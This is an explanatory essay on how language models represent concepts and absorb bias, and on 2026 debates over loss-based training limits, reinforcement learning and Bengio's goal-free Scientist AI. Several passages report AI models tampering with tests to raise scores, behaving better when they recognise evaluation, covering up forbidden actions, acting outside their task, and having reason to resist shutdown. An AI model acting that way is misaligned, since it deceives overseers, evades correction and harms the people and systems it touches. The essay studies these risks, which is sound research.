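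*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that transformers almost certainly do not encode all features as clean, separate directions. The weaker claim that some features are roughly linear has plenty of support. The difference matters a lot for safety, because a monitor for deception is useful only if it also catches kinds of deception that its builders did not collect examples of.

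A model also has to represent many more concepts than its vectors have numbers. It can do this by letting the concepts' directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. For example, three concepts can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If a text contains only the first concept, with a strength of 1, probes for the three concepts give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring negative values leaves the right answer. If the text contains the first two concepts, the probes give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each concept appears half as strong as it is. Researchers have tried to separate overlapping concepts with *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that rewrite each hidden vector as a combination of a few items from a long list. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), growing evidence suggests that these often do worse than simple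 linear methods.

Some researchers now think the overlap is less of an obstacle than it seemed. Each unit in a transformer's hidden layers, often called a neuron, adds its value times one fixed vector to the result. The toy network works in much the same way. When its first hidden unit is positive, it raises the scores of *slept* and *barked* and lowers the score of *the*, so it favours verbs. The second raises the scores of *cat*, *dog* and *slept*, a group that is harder to name. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts, promoting the token *John* both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author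 of the fourth Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Even if this is right, researchers who can read a fact shared by many neurons would still be far from able to delete it.

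Another approach is to translate hidden vectors into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden vector in ordinary text and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. A description that loses information gives a poor reconstruction, and training adjusts both models to reduce the error. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes had an internal representation of being tested that its written output did not mention. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the team checked such findings with other methods.

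Anthropic's interpretability team was long the main advocate of reverse-engineering models completely, but it has turned to more immediate uses of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that safety staff need to detect misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, and to find its causes after an incident.

### What the vectors absorb

Vectors that summarise which words occur together also record what people habitually write about one another. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured this with a version of a psychological test. The original test times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. For vectors, Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with cosines:

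s(w) = average cosine of w with pleasant words − average cosine of w with unpleasant words

"Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases" (2017) scored each word by its average cosine similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant words. To compare flowers with insects, it subtracted the average insect score from the average flower score and divided by the standard deviation over all the flower and insect words. For example, if flowers average 0.2, insects average −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the effect size is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The paper reported an effect size of 1.5 for GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The vectors also associated European-American first names with pleasant words more than African-American first names, with an effect size of 1.41. They associated male names with career words and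 female names with family words, with an effect size of 1.81.

Some of these associations accurately describe the world. Across 50 occupations, the vectors' association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in the job in the United States. Training a network to predict text encourages it to learn this pattern, which helps it predict whether *he* or *she* comes next. The loss contains no term that separates a useful regularity from an unfair assumption about a particular person. N-gram counts contain the same regularities, but a network also applies what it has learned about one name to similar names, just as learning that *slept* follows *cat* makes it more likely to predict *slept* after *dog*.

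Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried to remove gender from vectors with geometry. They took ten pairs such as *she* and *he*, found the direction g that the differences have in common, and subtracted each neutral word's component along it:

new w = w − (w · g) g

where g has a length of 1. Suppose g is (1, 0), *nurse* is (−0.3, 0.8), *receptionist* is (−0.4, 0.7) and *captain* is (0.3, −0.5). The correction gives (0, 0.8), (0, 0.7) and (0, −0.5), and none of the three words now leans towards either gender. In analogies that a program generated from word2vec vectors, crowd workers judged 19% to be gender stereotypes before the correction and 6% after it, and the vectors did about as well as before on standard tests.

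Even after the correction, *nurse* and *receptionist* are close together and far from *captain*, because the second number also carries the distinction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found the same problem in real vectors, where the correction removed what the test measured but left most of the pattern in place. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender in the original vectors and had a program sort the corrected vectors into two clusters, without any labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words correctly assigned 89% of 4,000 others.

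Large models show a similar split between what they state and what they associate. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid prejudice and that did well on standard bias tests. They gave the models lists of words such as *salary*, *office*, *wedding* and *children*, and asked them to write one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, after each. The answers followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The strength of these associations also helped predict the models' small decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop. Asking a model for its opinion of a group would not reveal these associations.

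Current language models learn biased associations by predicting text, and later training discourages them from expressing those associations openly. As with unlearning, a developer who tests only the behaviour that the later training targeted will overestimate how much the model has changed.

### Loss as a measure of ability

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using a language model's loss, the oldest score in the field, to limit how fast AI advances. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large corpus. If so, the predictor's loss should indicate how much intelligence there is to harness. Companies normally keep this loss secret, but Pachocki published it for OpenAI's models since 2022 and asked other developers to adopt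 the measure.

The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase and was kept out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on it and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 is a fall in perplexity from 2.69 to 2.14. The numbers are low because code is repetitive and most of its tokens are easy to predict. The change looks small because, as with LAMBADA, few tokens depend on real understanding.

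In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (passage quoted in full in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. If the loss kept falling at the recent rate, the next models would reach 0.70 in two to three months.

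Pachocki proposes *common limits* based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or when it should start.

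Loss has advantages for this purpose because one number reflects a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test. It does not max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model may first become dangerous to run.

Loss per token also has the old problem that it can't be compared directly between models that split text differently. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out, so their loss per token is lower. Converting to loss per character fixes that. The shape of OpenAI's curve is less certain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the recent acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, and adds that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Ord's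 concern is partly that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve as well, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

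Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, gives the figures in the table. The capability index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
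|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Over longer periods, though, the two measures move together. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4 on the index, and 0.225 for an unreleased model of November 2026, which scored 186.3.

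Kaplan also objects that a developer can easily make the loss look worse. The toy network illustrates how little this may harm the model. After *the cat*, it gives *barked* a probability of 0.41 and *slept* 0.26. Halving all five scores before the softmax changes these to 0.30 and 0.24. If the next word is *barked*, the loss rises from 1.29 bits to 1.74, but the words keep the same ranking, and doubling the scores restores the original model. An auditor would catch a trick this crude, but Kaplan's examples are harder to police because they are ordinary technical choices, such as how to lower the learning rate at the end of training or whether to add a second objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses nothing by letting it rise. To look worse on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

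The most serious objection is that, under a limit, developers would probably take smaller pretrained models and apply more reinforcement learning to them, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a flaw in how one of them is scored can teach a model to chase scores in general. In automated tests of four models that went through the same later training, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained models got stronger: Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better.

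Four models from one company are limited evidence, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its good score may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. As loss falls, models can also do more without written reasoning, which is what worries Pachocki. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve at the same rate. Neither company has published data that would settle whether they will.

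In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that if everyone obeyed a limit on loss, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would still improve about half as fast as they have been. The estimate is based on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained in total (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%).

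By this estimate, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. It could slow progress less than that, because developers would move money and people to methods the cap does not cover. The comparison is with the open-weight frontier, and Ivanov is not sure it carries over to the leading closed models. One of his checks does help Pachocki's case. Losses on code, web text and other material correlated strongly across the models, and each gave about the same estimate, so testing on code may matter less than Ord suspected.

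Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, but would also measure models' capabilities after all training, test whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI research they do themselves. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and a new model would have to wait some days before helping with AI research. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues against limiting models at all and would rather cap computing power. Research continues under a limit on models, so unused ideas pile up, and progress may jump when someone stops complying.

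Existing laws mostly do use computing power to decide which models they cover, and the same data raise doubts about this approach. Laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, most Claude models released in 2026 used less. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assume AI becomes more capable through larger models.

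### From predicting to acting

The 2003 network could not influence its own training text. If it gave *slept* too little probability, training corrected it, and the next example was the next word of the corpus regardless of what it had predicted. Training therefore never favoured a prediction because of its consequences. The same is true of the first stage of training today, although a large model can imitate the writing of people who have aims. Its probabilities describe what someone might plausibly write, including things that are false or cruel. For example, a text that opens with a popular misconception will probably continue with it, so a good predictor has to give that continuation a high probability.

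In reinforcement learning, the model's own output determines what happens next. It runs a program, receives the result and tries again, and the correction at the end strengthens whatever led to a high score. If the score counts passed tests, the model can raise it by repairing the program or by tampering with the tests. The correction depends only on the score and the token probabilities, so it strengthens either behavior if the score is high. The table groups the concerns by source.

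| Concern | Already in the 2003 design? | What adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can look up or cleanly delete what the model has learned | Yes | Scale: billions of parameters instead of millions |
| Stereotypes from the training text | Yes | Later training that hides them from tests |
| Abilities that nobody planned or tested for | Hardly | Scale and better pretraining |
| Reasoning that nobody can read | Hardly, with one hidden layer | Depth and better pretraining |
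| Pursuit of a high score against the developer's intention | No | Reinforcement learning |
| Direct harm to computer systems or people | No | Use as agents, with tools and network access |

The last two rows help explain the incidents that alarmed developers in 2026. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki describes agents that, in one such incident, obeyed a rule against manipulating humans but took other actions outside their task. He writes that rewarding good behaviour works on average but depends on which situations training covered. Relying on the decent characters in human text can fail for a different reason, which is that enough training on very hard goals can teach a model to distort its decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

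The prediction objective does not by itself make a system dangerous or safe. The debate is about what to build on top of it, and Yoshua Bengio has become one of the main participants.

### Bengio's case for AI without goals

Bengio shifted much of his research to AI safety in 2023. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that developers should stop racing to build highly capable agents. In their view, the danger requires both intelligence and goals, and an agent with almost any goal has reason to resist being switched off. They propose a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world from observations "as opposed to taking actions in it to imitate or please humans".

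The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1% chance that an action causes harm, while another has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 50% chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%. A system that used only the most probable theory would estimate 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the machine as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

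Like the 2003 language model, a Scientist AI outputs probabilities. A language model estimates how likely people are to write a sentence, whereas a Scientist AI should estimate how likely the sentence is to be true, and treat the fact that someone wrote it as one more observation to explain. Averaging over all plausible theories takes far too much computation to do exactly, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The safety of the whole system would depend on how good the approximation is on questions unlike those in training.

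In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build such a system. Donors gave it about $30 million. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries. Its second edition, published in February 2026, warns that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. The report sets out evidence for governments and does not endorse the Scientist AI.

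Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed the fear that AI will threaten humanity. He expects language models to be a dead end and wants systems that do pursue objectives, with safety constraints built in. Arvind Narayanan, one of Caliskan's co-authors, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They think safety depends mostly on how people deploy a system, so no model design can guarantee it.

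Pachocki accepts much of Bengio's diagnosis but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common. Yet OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher, partly to work on alignment, and Pachocki thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time. A system that only answers questions could advise such a defence, but a person or another system would have to act on its answers, perhaps within seconds.

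The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that companies will prefer agents to tools because agents work without waiting for a person at each step and learn better by choosing their own experiments. A Scientist AI would make agents easier to build, because a short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then take that action. The program would have a goal even though the Scientist AI had none, and the only way to prevent this would be to control who may run such programs.
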